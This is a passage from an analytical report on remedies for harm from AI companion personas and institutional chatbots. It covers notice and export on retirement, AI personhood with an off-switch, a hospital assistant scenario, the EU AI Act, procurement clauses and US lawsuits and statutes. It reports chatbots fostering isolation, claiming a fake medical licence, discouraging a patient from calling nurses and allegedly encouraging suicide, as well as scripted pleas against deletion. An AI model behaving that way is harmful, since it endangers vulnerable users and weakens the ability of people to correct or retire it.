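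Whether users' reliance is reasonable depends on what the company offered them. Someone who bought Replika's lifetime subscription for $299.99 had good reason to expect the companion to last, while a free user of a service that often changes its models had less reason to expect that. People who became attached to GPT-4o after August 2025 knew that OpenAI had already removed it once, although they may have learned from its quick return that protest works.

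After Replika and Soulmate, no companion company can plausibly claim it did not expect users to grieve. It is harder to foresee how long the harm will last, or whether some users will eventually be better off. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a user named Chen, who used ByteDance's Doubao to build a companion modelled on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. The habit became an addiction and made her cling to the past. When Doubao removed its companions in July 2026, she grieved and paid for another version on a different platform instead of moving on.

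The argument is weakest where it infers a duty to continue from foreseeable harm. A therapist also invites trust and knows that retiring will upset some patients. The therapist may still retire, but should give notice and help patients find someone else. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly argued that someone who leads others to rely on them must take reasonable steps to prevent those people from suffering a loss, and that a timely warning may be enough, whereas a promise normally has to be kept.

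On this view, a company owes most users a careful ending. It owes them continued access to the persona only if it promised that, as a lifetime subscription arguably does. Even then, a promise to one user can't oblige the company to keep harming another. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found more than 80,000 posts about the end of AI relationships in five Reddit communities. It takes a compatible view, arguing that ending such a relationship is often essential but becomes traumatic when a company cuts users off without helping them through the change.

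### Notice, transition, export and a say

What companies have offered so far varies a great deal.

| Change | Warning | What users could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | Restore the old behaviour from 24 March, if they had joined before 1 February |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | About a week | Recreate the character on another service |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Return to it within days, if they paid |
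| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | Move to a newer model |
| Doubao companions, July 2026 | Less than two weeks | Move the character to a sister app within three months |

Article 20 of China's 2026 Measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, requires a provider to notify users before it stops offering a companion service, or to publish an announcement promptly if advance notice is impossible. The article sets no minimum notice period. Latham & Watkins understand it to apply when a provider ends a service entirely. On that reading, a platform could withdraw Wren without notifying Dana if it kept its other companions.

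The exception for cases where notice is impossible is sensible, since giving two weeks' notice before removing a dangerous persona could prolong the danger. But a company can often stop the dangerous behaviour immediately and still give users time to read their old chats and prepare for the persona's removal.

Nobody seems to have compared notice periods. Notice doesn't prevent grief, since #keep4o posts reached their peak around the final retirement, which OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier. But it gives people a chance to say goodbye, which one user in Lai's study regretted not having. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of *"Death" of a Chatbot*, endings that users chose generally brought more closure than abrupt ones imposed by a platform. This is an argument for a period of weeks in which users can pick their own last day.

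A transition period is useful only if users have an acceptable replacement. Doubao's users could move their characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, until 15 October. Tang, who used her characters to develop stories, told Sixth Tone that Maoxiang showed advertisements and that its AI easily fell out of character. She soon gave up. A company could find such problems beforehand by running the same conversations on both services, and could let users try the replacement before the original closes. Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature without a transition period.

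Article 16 of the Measures also gives Chinese users a right to copy or delete their chat records. An export helped many Soulmate users, but it may preserve the less important part of a companion. De Freitas and colleagues cite psychological research in which people thought a change in someone's morals or personality altered that person's identity more than a loss of memories did. Exported chats contain the memories, but much of the personality may depend on a model that the user can't export.

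Exporting a persona can also spread the original problem. Dana should be able to keep her conversations, but the platform has no duty to give her a working copy of Wren that includes the line "suspicious of anyone who upsets you". It could give her the corrected description instead, with the author's permission. The file for a companion like Chen's might also include recordings of a real person's voice, and that person should have some control over it.

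Finally, users claim a say in the decision. Lai found demands framed in terms of rights in 16 of 31 posts (52%) that used strongly coercive words such as "forced", compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. The first group is small and the result is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that users object to how a company decides as well as to what it decides. Eom and colleagues describe the underlying imbalance, in which platforms control whether a relationship continues and users bear the consequences.

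The company should consult users about which features matter to them, how much time they need and whether a replacement is any good, because they know much more about these questions than it does. But users should not vote on whether a dangerous persona stays, since satisfied users will almost always outnumber the people it has harmed, and those who died can't vote. The company should publish its reasons for the final decision.

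### Whether the AI itself has a claim

Switching off a persona might also wrong the AI, if an AI can be wronged. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask what US law should do if some future system qualifies as a natural person, the legal category that covers human beings. They don't recommend building such a system, and they think no current language model qualifies. Their possible criteria include reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity, consciousness, and the ability to keep promises.

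Alexander and Simon distinguish an off-switch from a kill switch. An off-switch suspends a system but stores its weights and state, so that it can later resume where it stopped. A kill switch destroys the system. They assume that an AI person would have a right to continued existence, comparable to the human right to life. Suspension would leave that right intact and restrict only the system's liberty, as the law already does to people in quarantine or awaiting trial. It could even be milder than quarantine because the system would experience nothing while suspended.

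Alexander and Simon propose that a trusted monitoring AI immediately suspend an AI person that shows certain signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, with an agent representing the suspended system. The board could restore the system or keep it suspended. A continued suspension would need later reviews, and the government might have to justify each extension, to keep a temporary suspension from quietly becoming permanent. Deletion would be possible only after a trial for serious harm that the system had already caused, with a higher burden of proof. They would hold deletion to the same standards as a death penalty.

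Wren would not qualify. Alexander and Simon note that personas can show consistent traits but lack the lasting identity needed to hold them responsible for their actions. Wren consists of a short description, notes on 5,000 users and a model that also runs thousands of other characters. The title of another paper by Simon suggests that a conscious language model would be a playwright, not one of its characters. If so, withdrawing Wren would be like cutting a part from a play.

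Applying the proposal to Wren would also conflict with users' privacy. Preserving Wren's full state would mean keeping its notes on Dana, even if she asked the platform to delete them. Dana's request should prevail because she certainly has interests and Wren probably has none.

Alexander and Simon report that Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly or used significantly inside the company, at least for the company's lifetime, and has cited the models' possible welfare as a reason. The commitment doesn't cover the prompts and memories that make up much of a persona, and it doesn't give users access to the stored models. Keeping the weights might satisfy an AI's claim to continued existence, but it doesn't help someone who misses talking to the model.

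The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman have all opposed rights for AI, roughly on the grounds that such rights would make dangerous systems harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon answer the legal part of this objection fairly well, since courts already allow temporary detention for public safety. They are less convincing on the practical part, because repeated reviews would cost money and a board could mistakenly restore a dangerous system. They accept that some risk would remain.

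A persona's pleas should count for very little, because an author could add "terrified of being deleted" to Wren's description in seconds, and the model would probably play the part well. A company that profits from long conversations might want to keep the line. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, warn that companion design can exploit people's tendency to treat an AI as a person. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns because they are useful, rather than a fact to be discovered. On that approach, a duty to preserve Wren for reviewers to test would be worthwhile, but not a duty to keep Wren talking.

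Since there is no accepted test for consciousness, keeping a retired model's weights seems a reasonable precaution for a company that can afford it. But uncertainty about the AI's interests is no reason to delay suspending a persona that is hurting people.

### When a persona endangers one user in 10,000

Suppose an AI companion called Juno has 1,000,000 users. It makes 100 of them, most of whom are already in crisis, more likely to attempt suicide. The other 999,900 find it comforting.

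Removing Juno overnight would end the danger from Juno but might create another. If the sudden loss pushed one user in 5,000 into a comparable crisis, the removal would endanger 200 people to protect 100. Nobody knows the real rate, but the increase in suicidal expression after companion disruptions means a company can't assume it is zero. But removal happens only once, while Juno would keep endangering new users as long as it stayed in service.

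The people in danger are hard to find, so excluding only them is less fair than it sounds. A classifier with the error rates assumed earlier for crisis detection would miss ten of the 100 people in danger and flag 9,999 who were in no danger from Juno, so fewer than one exclusion in 100 would be correct. Even a correct exclusion would take a companion away from someone in crisis. A human moderator therefore needs to confirm the danger before a user is excluded, and a plain assistant needs to keep talking to that user.

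The company could also restrict Juno for everyone. It might find through testing that most of the danger comes from one habit, such as agreeing when users say that nobody would miss them. If ending that habit removed four-fifths of the danger, 20 people would still be at risk, and everyone else would keep nearly all of Juno. But a restriction can also cause grief, as Replika's did.

| Remedy | Users still in danger from Juno | Effect on the other 999,900 |
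|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 0 | All lose Juno, and some may enter a crisis |
| Exclusion by classifier alone | 10 | 9,999 wrongly lose Juno |
| Restriction of one habit | 20 | All lose the habit |
| Restriction for new users only | 100 | No change |

The last row resembles Replika's compromise of March 2023, which restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before the change. That made some sense because existing users had come to rely on the feature, while new users had nothing to lose. The same approach would be a poor remedy for Juno, because the people in danger are existing users.

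Juno's company can't justify leaving Juno unchanged merely by arguing that 999,900 comforted users outweigh 100 endangered ones. The risk falls mainly on people already in crisis, while most of the comfort goes to others. People accept medicines with rare but fatal side effects, but a patient who takes that risk usually stands to benefit from the medicine too.

The company should first restrict the habit, test Juno again, and move users to the plain assistant when a moderator confirms that they are in danger. If the danger comes from what makes Juno comforting, such as its agreement with whatever users say, restricting it will leave little of Juno worth keeping. The company should then close Juno to new users that day, move anyone known to be at risk to the plain assistant, and give everyone else a few weeks with a restricted version, a copy of their chats and a final date.

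## Hospitals, schools and agencies: remedies for institutions that deploy a persona

Juno's company could restrict or close Juno because it ran the character itself. An institution that deploys a persona often has less control. Suppose a hospital offers patients an assistant called Nell, which explains medicines and discharge letters on a bedside tablet. The hospital wrote Nell's system prompt, a software supplier hosts the service, and the model belongs to a developer that has no contract with the hospital. A patient upset by Nell will complain to the hospital, but the hospital can't inspect the model and may not learn that the model has changed until patients notice.

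### Answering for a chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it answered that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew, applied and got no refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

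Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline had to take reasonable care that its answers were accurate, and customers did not have to check one page against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

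The tribunal's reasoning seems to apply equally to Nell, although other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision and the chatbot's mistake was not persona harm. A neutral character with the same wrong information would also have misled Moffatt. Moffatt won even though Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A patient could similarly hold the hospital responsible for Nell's answers without finding out which company caused the fault.

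Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone reasonably relied on a false or misleading statement and suffered a loss as a result. If Nell claimed to be a nurse and a patient followed its advice, that might qualify. A patient whom Nell called "darling" would have no such claim and would need a complaints procedure more than a court. Moffatt asked only for money, so the decision did not require the airline to change the chatbot.

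### A deployer that switched its own chatbot off

In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) was closing its human helpline after more than 20 years and promoting a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, tried it. Tessa suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots, the association announced that it had taken Tessa down (Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023)).

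NEDA needed only the authority to withdraw Tessa and a way to do it, not an understanding of the software. It was much less able to prevent the problem. The researchers who designed Tessa had given it only prewritten answers, because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a feature that could write new answers. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told the charity about it.

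NEDA had also received earlier warnings. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots in which Tessa urged the head of another eating disorder charity to choose "healthy" snacks. The wording was quickly removed. Cass said it came from the prewritten script, but the psychologist who had led Tessa's design denied that her team wrote it. Cass also said that NEDA reported another bad answer in early 2023, this time from the new feature, and that Cass dealt with it right away. NEDA's chief executive did not know which incident Cass meant. A dated record of every script and software version would have settled the first dispute and might have shown NEDA months earlier that Tessa could write its own answers.

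Switching Tessa off was the right decision, but NEDA was closing the most obvious substitute at the same time. A hospital that introduces Nell to save nurses' time should keep enough nurses to manage without it.

### The duty to suspend under EU law

EU law will require deployers of some systems to do what NEDA chose to do. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must suspend its use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities (European Commission, *Article 26*).

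The trigger suits persona harm fairly well because a deployer needs only a reason for concern, not proof of the cause. But the paragraph does not explain when the deployer may resume, or what it should offer people in the meantime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the obligations also do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices. This timetable now includes the delay that the Commission proposed in 2025.

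Nell may never be covered, because the act's list of high-risk uses includes prioritising emergency patients but not explaining a discharge letter. A school's tutor persona would be high-risk if it graded pupils, but probably not if it only helped them practise fractions.

Deployers must also keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If Nell's supplier holds all the logs, the hospital doesn't have to keep any under this rule, and it can check what Nell wrote to a patient only if its contract gives it access.

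### When the deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 can move the heavier duties of a provider, such as risk management, technical documentation and assessment before launch, onto the institution. This happens in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
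- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose the hospital lets Nell decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Nell's tone and model stay the same, but the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must give the hospital information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The original provider can therefore add a sentence to its terms that leaves the hospital with a provider's duties but little of the information needed to meet them.

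The hospital could also be a provider from the start. The act's definition includes an organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A hospital that commissions its own triage assistant would fit this description.

The rule on modification could discourage repairs if deployers misunderstand it. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Telling a triage assistant to stop using endearments probably doesn't meet that test, whereas retraining its model might. The provider could remove the doubt by listing in its instructions the changes to tone and wording that its assessment already covers.

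### One suspension leaves the model running elsewhere

If the hospital suspends Nell, it protects its own patients, but the developer's model keeps running for everyone else. Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and a persona built on a shared model is a simple example. A second hospital may be using a persona with the same fault under another name and not know it.

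Notification matters partly because a single hospital sees too few cases to tell a real change from chance. Suppose 40 hospitals use the same model, and each averages one complaint a month about its assistant's manner. An update triples the rate. A hospital that gets three complaints can't conclude much, because it would get three or more in about 8% of ordinary months. But all 40 hospitals together would get about 120 complaints instead of 40, which chance could not plausibly explain.

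Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to report to people who could combine figures from several hospitals, but it does not require anyone to alert the other hospitals. The provider must inform deployers when it corrects a system that it believes breaks the act, but not merely because one hospital stopped using the system. Hospitals could alert each other through a shared register of suspensions, much as they already report faults in medical equipment.

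### What a contract can secure

A contract can give an institution rights against its supplier where the law gives none. Some of the most detailed published terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US federal agencies. Its clause on large language models took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure. The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is another useful model.

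| Term | What it would give the hospital | Closest published example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | A model that stays the same until its retirement date | Anthropic's dated model versions |
| Notice of changes in behaviour | A reason to test Nell before patients complain | GSA: within seven days of identifying a material decline |
| Rollback on request | The previous version, if an update goes wrong | Energy Department: free correction of faults, but no right to the old version |
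| Log access | Evidence for complaints | Energy Department: tools to log and audit conversations |
| Exit terms | Time to test a replacement, and control of the data | GSA: 30 days with a major successor, 15 with a minor one |
| Indemnity | Payment for claims that the supplier's fault causes | Developers' promises to cover copyright claims |

Using a fixed version of a model only delays change. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire a September 2025 version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November, 61 days later. If the hospital's safety committee met monthly and needed two meetings to approve new software, it would have almost no time to spare.

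GSA's period for testing a successor would help, but the supplier only has to make "reasonable efforts" to provide it. If the model belongs to another company, as Nell's does, the supplier only has to pass on a retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. The White House budget office warned agencies in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), that what they can get through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

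GSA's notice requirement covers factual accuracy, weaker guardrails and "behavioral constraints", so it could include a persona that has become too intimate. But the seven days start when the supplier identifies the problem. The Energy Department requires advance notice, but only of changes likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. A hospital should ask for both, and should list warmth, flattery and claims of human identity among the behaviours covered.

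Under GSA's clause, the government may also run its own automated tests on the system as users receive it. This matters for personas because a test of the model alone would miss the system prompt and memory that help shape Nell's behavior.

When a contract ends, GSA's clause requires the supplier to permanently delete government data, including retrained model weights and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The hospital should give that written direction for any material still needed to review an open complaint.

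Developers' indemnities are unlikely to protect a hospital against patients' injury claims. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would defend business customers against certain copyright claims over AI output. That would not cover a claim by a patient whom Nell dissuaded from calling a nurse. The hospital would have to negotiate separate cover for injury, and a developer could reasonably refuse to pay for harm caused by a prompt that the hospital wrote.

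Few institutions can dictate contract terms as the government can. GSA's clause overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A single school would probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract, but 200 schools buying a tutor persona together might not have to.

A powerful buyer can also demand the wrong things. GSA's first draft, in March 2026, would have barred systems from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA dropped this ban in June, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). A similar term in a hospital's contract could stop the developer's safeguards from working when a patient in crisis asks Nell about an overdose.

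### Charging the vendor for the removal

If an institution has to pay to move data, retrain staff and find a replacement when it removes a persona, it has a reason to tolerate a bad one. An order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal contracts for large language models to make the vendor pay "decommissioning costs" if an agency ends the contract because the vendor breached it and did not fix the breach within a reasonable time (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025).

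Agencies have applied the idea unevenly. In its memo, the budget office told agencies to make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they could terminate a contract if the vendor refused to correct a fault. The Energy Department's clause lets the department withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation or pursue termination. Neither the memo nor the clause mentions decommissioning costs.

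GSA's drafts did include it. The June version capped the vendor's liability at a percentage of the contract's value, which the contracting officer would set in advance. It also required written notice and a chance to correct the fault before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). None of these documents reports an agency charging a vendor.

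The cap can matter more than the charge. Suppose the hospital's contract for Nell is worth $400,000 and removing Nell costs $150,000. If the cap is 10% of the contract price, the supplier pays $40,000 and the hospital pays the other $110,000. A very low cap would leave the hospital with almost as much reason to keep Nell as it had before. Without a cap, small suppliers might not bid, so it seems better to base the cap on the estimated cost of removal than on the contract price.

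The federal standard also suits persona harm poorly. It requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological "dogma". An assistant that pretends to love a patient might fail the truthfulness test, but one that is merely intrusive would pass both tests. Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The order creates no right that the public can enforce, so a patient at a veterans' hospital could not use it to have an assistant removed. A hospital would do better to adopt the charge and write its own standard of conduct.

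### When the developer cuts off the deployer

A developer can also stop a deployer from using its system. Under California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, a large provider of generative AI must revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's hidden labelling. The customer must then stop using the system, and public lawyers can ask a court to enforce this.

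The law covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not affect Nell if Nell only wrote to patients. If Nell also had a synthetic voice, and a contractor disabled the label to make the audio files smaller, the developer would have to cut the hospital off within 96 hours, even though an engineer might restore the label in one. The revocation rule includes no hearing, no warning and no transition for the people who use the system. A better rule would let the customer correct an accidental change within the same 96 hours.

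Developers more often rely on their own terms of use. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that had used its technology to build a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting his campaign. OpenAI's rules barred political campaigning and impersonation without consent, and the chatbot went offline. A developer can use this power to protect the public when a deployer refuses to act, without needing a regulator. But it could also suspend a hospital over an unpaid bill.

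A deployer can also lose a model through no fault of its own. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, the company had 90 minutes to take one of them down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. A hospital that depended on that model would have needed a substitute that was already working, because no notice period in a contract would have helped.

### An update changes Nell overnight

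Suppose the supplier moves Nell to a new version of the model one Monday night. On Tuesday Nell calls an 80-year-old patient "my darling" and tells her it has been thinking about her. Another patient mentions chest pain, and Nell replies that there is no need to bother the nurses because "we have each other". The developer no longer offers the old version.

The hospital should take Nell off the bedside tablets that morning, whether or not article 26(5) applies. The tablets can show the call button and a page of prewritten answers, and nurses can answer any other questions. The hospital should also preserve the logs and tell the supplier, which should tell the developer and its other customers.

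The hospital should next search Tuesday's conversations for any in which Nell discouraged a patient from calling staff, and a clinician should visit or telephone each of those patients. If the supplier takes a week to release the logs, the hospital can't do this in time.

The hospital can then find out whether a new system prompt is enough. Suppose it has saved 200 invented patient questions and the answers Nell gave before the update.

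| Version tested | Overfamiliar answers | Answers that discourage calling a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| New model, old prompt | 58 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| New model, stricter prompt | 11 of 200 | 1 of 200 |
| A different model, stricter prompt | 3 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The stricter prompt removes most of the endearments, but one dangerous answer in 200 is still too many. If Nell answers 500 questions a day, two or three answers would be dangerous. The different model looks better, but 200 questions are too few to prove it. To be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 answers without a failure. Software can run and grade that many in a night, though staff would have to check a sample of its judgements. The hospital should keep the questions on its own computers, because vendors can shut down testing tools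 too. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its Evals tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, the day the Claude version was due to retire.

Until a version passes, Nell could return for low-risk work such as explaining visiting hours. The tablet should also display the call button whenever a patient mentions pain, relying on a fixed list of words as well as any judgement by the model to detect this. If no version passes, the hospital should withdraw Nell.

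A right to a rollback would not have helped on Tuesday, since the supplier can't restore a model that the developer has stopped offering. The contract should instead require the supplier to keep the previous version available for a fixed period after every update, perhaps 90 days, and to obtain the same promise from the developer. If the developer refuses, the hospital could choose a model with open weights and run its own copy, which nobody else can change or retire. But it would have to secure and maintain the model itself, which a large hospital group might manage and a village clinic could not.

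Some patients may miss the new Nell. A man who has had no visitors for three weeks, for example, might have enjoyed being called "darling". The hospital could let him choose a warmer tone, as long as the warmer version has passed the same test on calling a nurse. It could also ask a volunteer to visit him.

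## Lawsuits, statutes and bankruptcy: can a harmed person enforce a remedy?

A hospital can negotiate its rights before it signs a contract, but a person harmed by a persona has to rely on whatever rights the law provides, usually by suing or by persuading a public official to sue. US states have recently added to these rights, but the best-known suits by families against Character.AI ended in settlements, and the company is now bankrupt.

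### California's private right to sue

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 and includes a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for a public authority. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can seek an injunction, reasonable legal fees and costs, and damages of either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

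In the American law of standing, "injury in fact" means a concrete harm to the person suing, not a general objection to how a company behaves. The act refers to a "person" rather than a "user", so a bereaved parent could also qualify.

Suppose a platform knows that a girl is 15 but never reminds her to take a break, which the act requires at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Over several months she should have received 40 reminders. Her parents can show that the omission made her ill and that treatment cost $6,000. If each missing reminder counts as a violation, the minimum is 40 × $1,000 = $40,000, and the family receives that. If the missing feature counts as a single violation, the minimum is $1,000, so the family receives the $6,000 instead. The act doesn't define a violation, so courts will have to choose. The right to legal fees matters in both cases, because few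 lawyers could afford to bring a $6,000 claim without it.

A bigger limit is that the act prohibits very little of what makes a persona harmful. For adults, it mainly requires platforms to have a protocol for suicidal users and to give notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It doesn't forbid flattery, pretended love or turning a user against her family. If Wren's platform had a proper protocol and Dana knew Wren was an AI, she would have no claim under SB 243, however isolated she had become.

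The injunction could be more powerful than the damages. An operator must prevent its companions from engaging with users unless it maintains the protocol, so a court could presumably order a platform without one to stop its companions from talking to Californians. This is the closest the act comes to a private right to have a persona switched off. But the platform could bring its companions back by adopting a protocol, without changing any of its characters.

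### Enforcement in other states

Published counts of chatbot laws differ because they cover different things. In September 2026, Tobey and colleagues counted twelve companion chatbot laws: those of New York, California and Hawaii, and nine that start in 2027, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The count leaves out at least eight laws that deal only with mental health chatbots. It also leaves out general laws such as New Hampshire's, which treats a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm as child endangerment, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) has a much larger figure, nearly 126 in 37 states, because it covers bills introduced rather than laws passed.

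Four of the twelve show the main ways of enforcing such a law.

| Law | Start | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | November 2025 | The attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Anyone whom a violation injures |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | January 2027 | Anyone whom a violation injures |
| Washington's HB 2225 | January 2027 | The attorney general, and people injured in their "business or property" |

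Washington's wording comes from its general consumer protection statute, which a family might use to recover subscription fees. But the state's courts don't count grief or psychological injury as harm to property, so a private right to sue can exclude the injuries that matter most in persona cases.

An attorney general can demand company documents before suing and can ask for changes that protect every user in the state. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026)). It accuses Character.AI of exposing children to sexual content and self-harm, and seeks an injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement, the surrender of improper profits (State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*). The penalties would normally go to the state, not the children.

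Pennsylvania's suit concerns one Character.AI persona, Emilie, which claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania medical licence (Tech Brew's *The chatbot who cried doctor*). The company responded that users create its characters for entertainment and that all of them carry "robust disclaimers". The disclaimers are a weak answer if the character contradicts them. This is clearly persona harm, because nothing would have prompted a neutral assistant on the same model to invent a licence.

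New York's newest law goes further than SB 243 in regulating a chatbot's character. S9051B, signed on 28 October 2026, restricts twelve categories of features for users under 18, including simulated emotions, flattery and personal opinions, as Brinsa explains in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026). The law also restricts using what a child has confided about health or personal matters in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours before. It can cover general assistants as well as companions, and the operator must treat each user as a child until it has established that the user is an adult. The attorney general can add features to the restricted list by regulation.

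The law applies if a design feature produces the restricted behaviour "at any point" in an interaction. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that a single unexpected reply might therefore make an operator liable. Complaints would be easy to prove, because one transcript could establish a breach. But almost any model will flatter a child once in several thousand conversations. California's newer SB 1119 generally requires "reasonable measures" instead, along with risk assessments and independent audits. A measured failure rate, like those in Wren's tests, would be a fairer basis for liability than a single reply or a company's description of its own precautions.

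The Forum also gives an example of how the memory rule could do harm. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a peanut chocolate bar on Tuesday, the chatbot might not be allowed to use the allergy information to warn them.

### What courts ordered and what families settled

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

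In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. At that stage a court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. The parties then settled, and the case was over by the end of October 2026 without a jury hearing it.

Two Texas families asked for a much broader remedy in December 2024. They wanted the court to take Character.AI offline until the company proved that it had fixed the defects, which would have suspended every character on the service, including millions that nobody had complained about. One family's 17-year-old had complained to a chatbot about limits on his screen time, and it allegedly replied that it could understand why some children kill their parents. State attorneys general cited this allegation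 in a letter published by their national association (NAAG, 2025).

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Texas suit, the Garcia suit, and others from Colorado and New York, so no court decided whether a harmed family can have a whole companion service suspended. A judge might well have thought the request too broad, since the families could have asked instead for a ban on open-ended chats with minors. Character.AI had already introduced such a ban in late 2025, and announced it as its own decision (Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

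Suits against OpenAI concern a general assistant rather than a companion app. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, which they say ChatGPT encouraged. Besides damages, they asked for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. These measures would change ChatGPT's behaviour without removing it. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

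The table sorts the main results by how binding they were.

| Status | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordered | Most of Garcia's claims could proceed. In a separate case, an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account stayed locked for a few weeks. |
| Agreed | Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia, the Texas families and others. |
| Done voluntarily | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s. |
| Never decided in the settled cases | Whether the chatbots caused the injuries, whether their words are protected speech, and whether a court would take the service offline. |

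A settlement gives a family money and certainty, and spares them a trial about their child's last months. Settling was probably right for many of them. But a settlement sets no precedent, and when the terms are private, the next family can't learn what the company knew or promised.

### Disputes over causation

In an American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. Statistics about a persona will often not meet this standard. If a persona raises the risk of some injury by 60%, about as much as training models to be warmer raised their error rate, it accounts for only 37.5% of the injuries among its users. It would account for more than half only if it more than doubled the risk.

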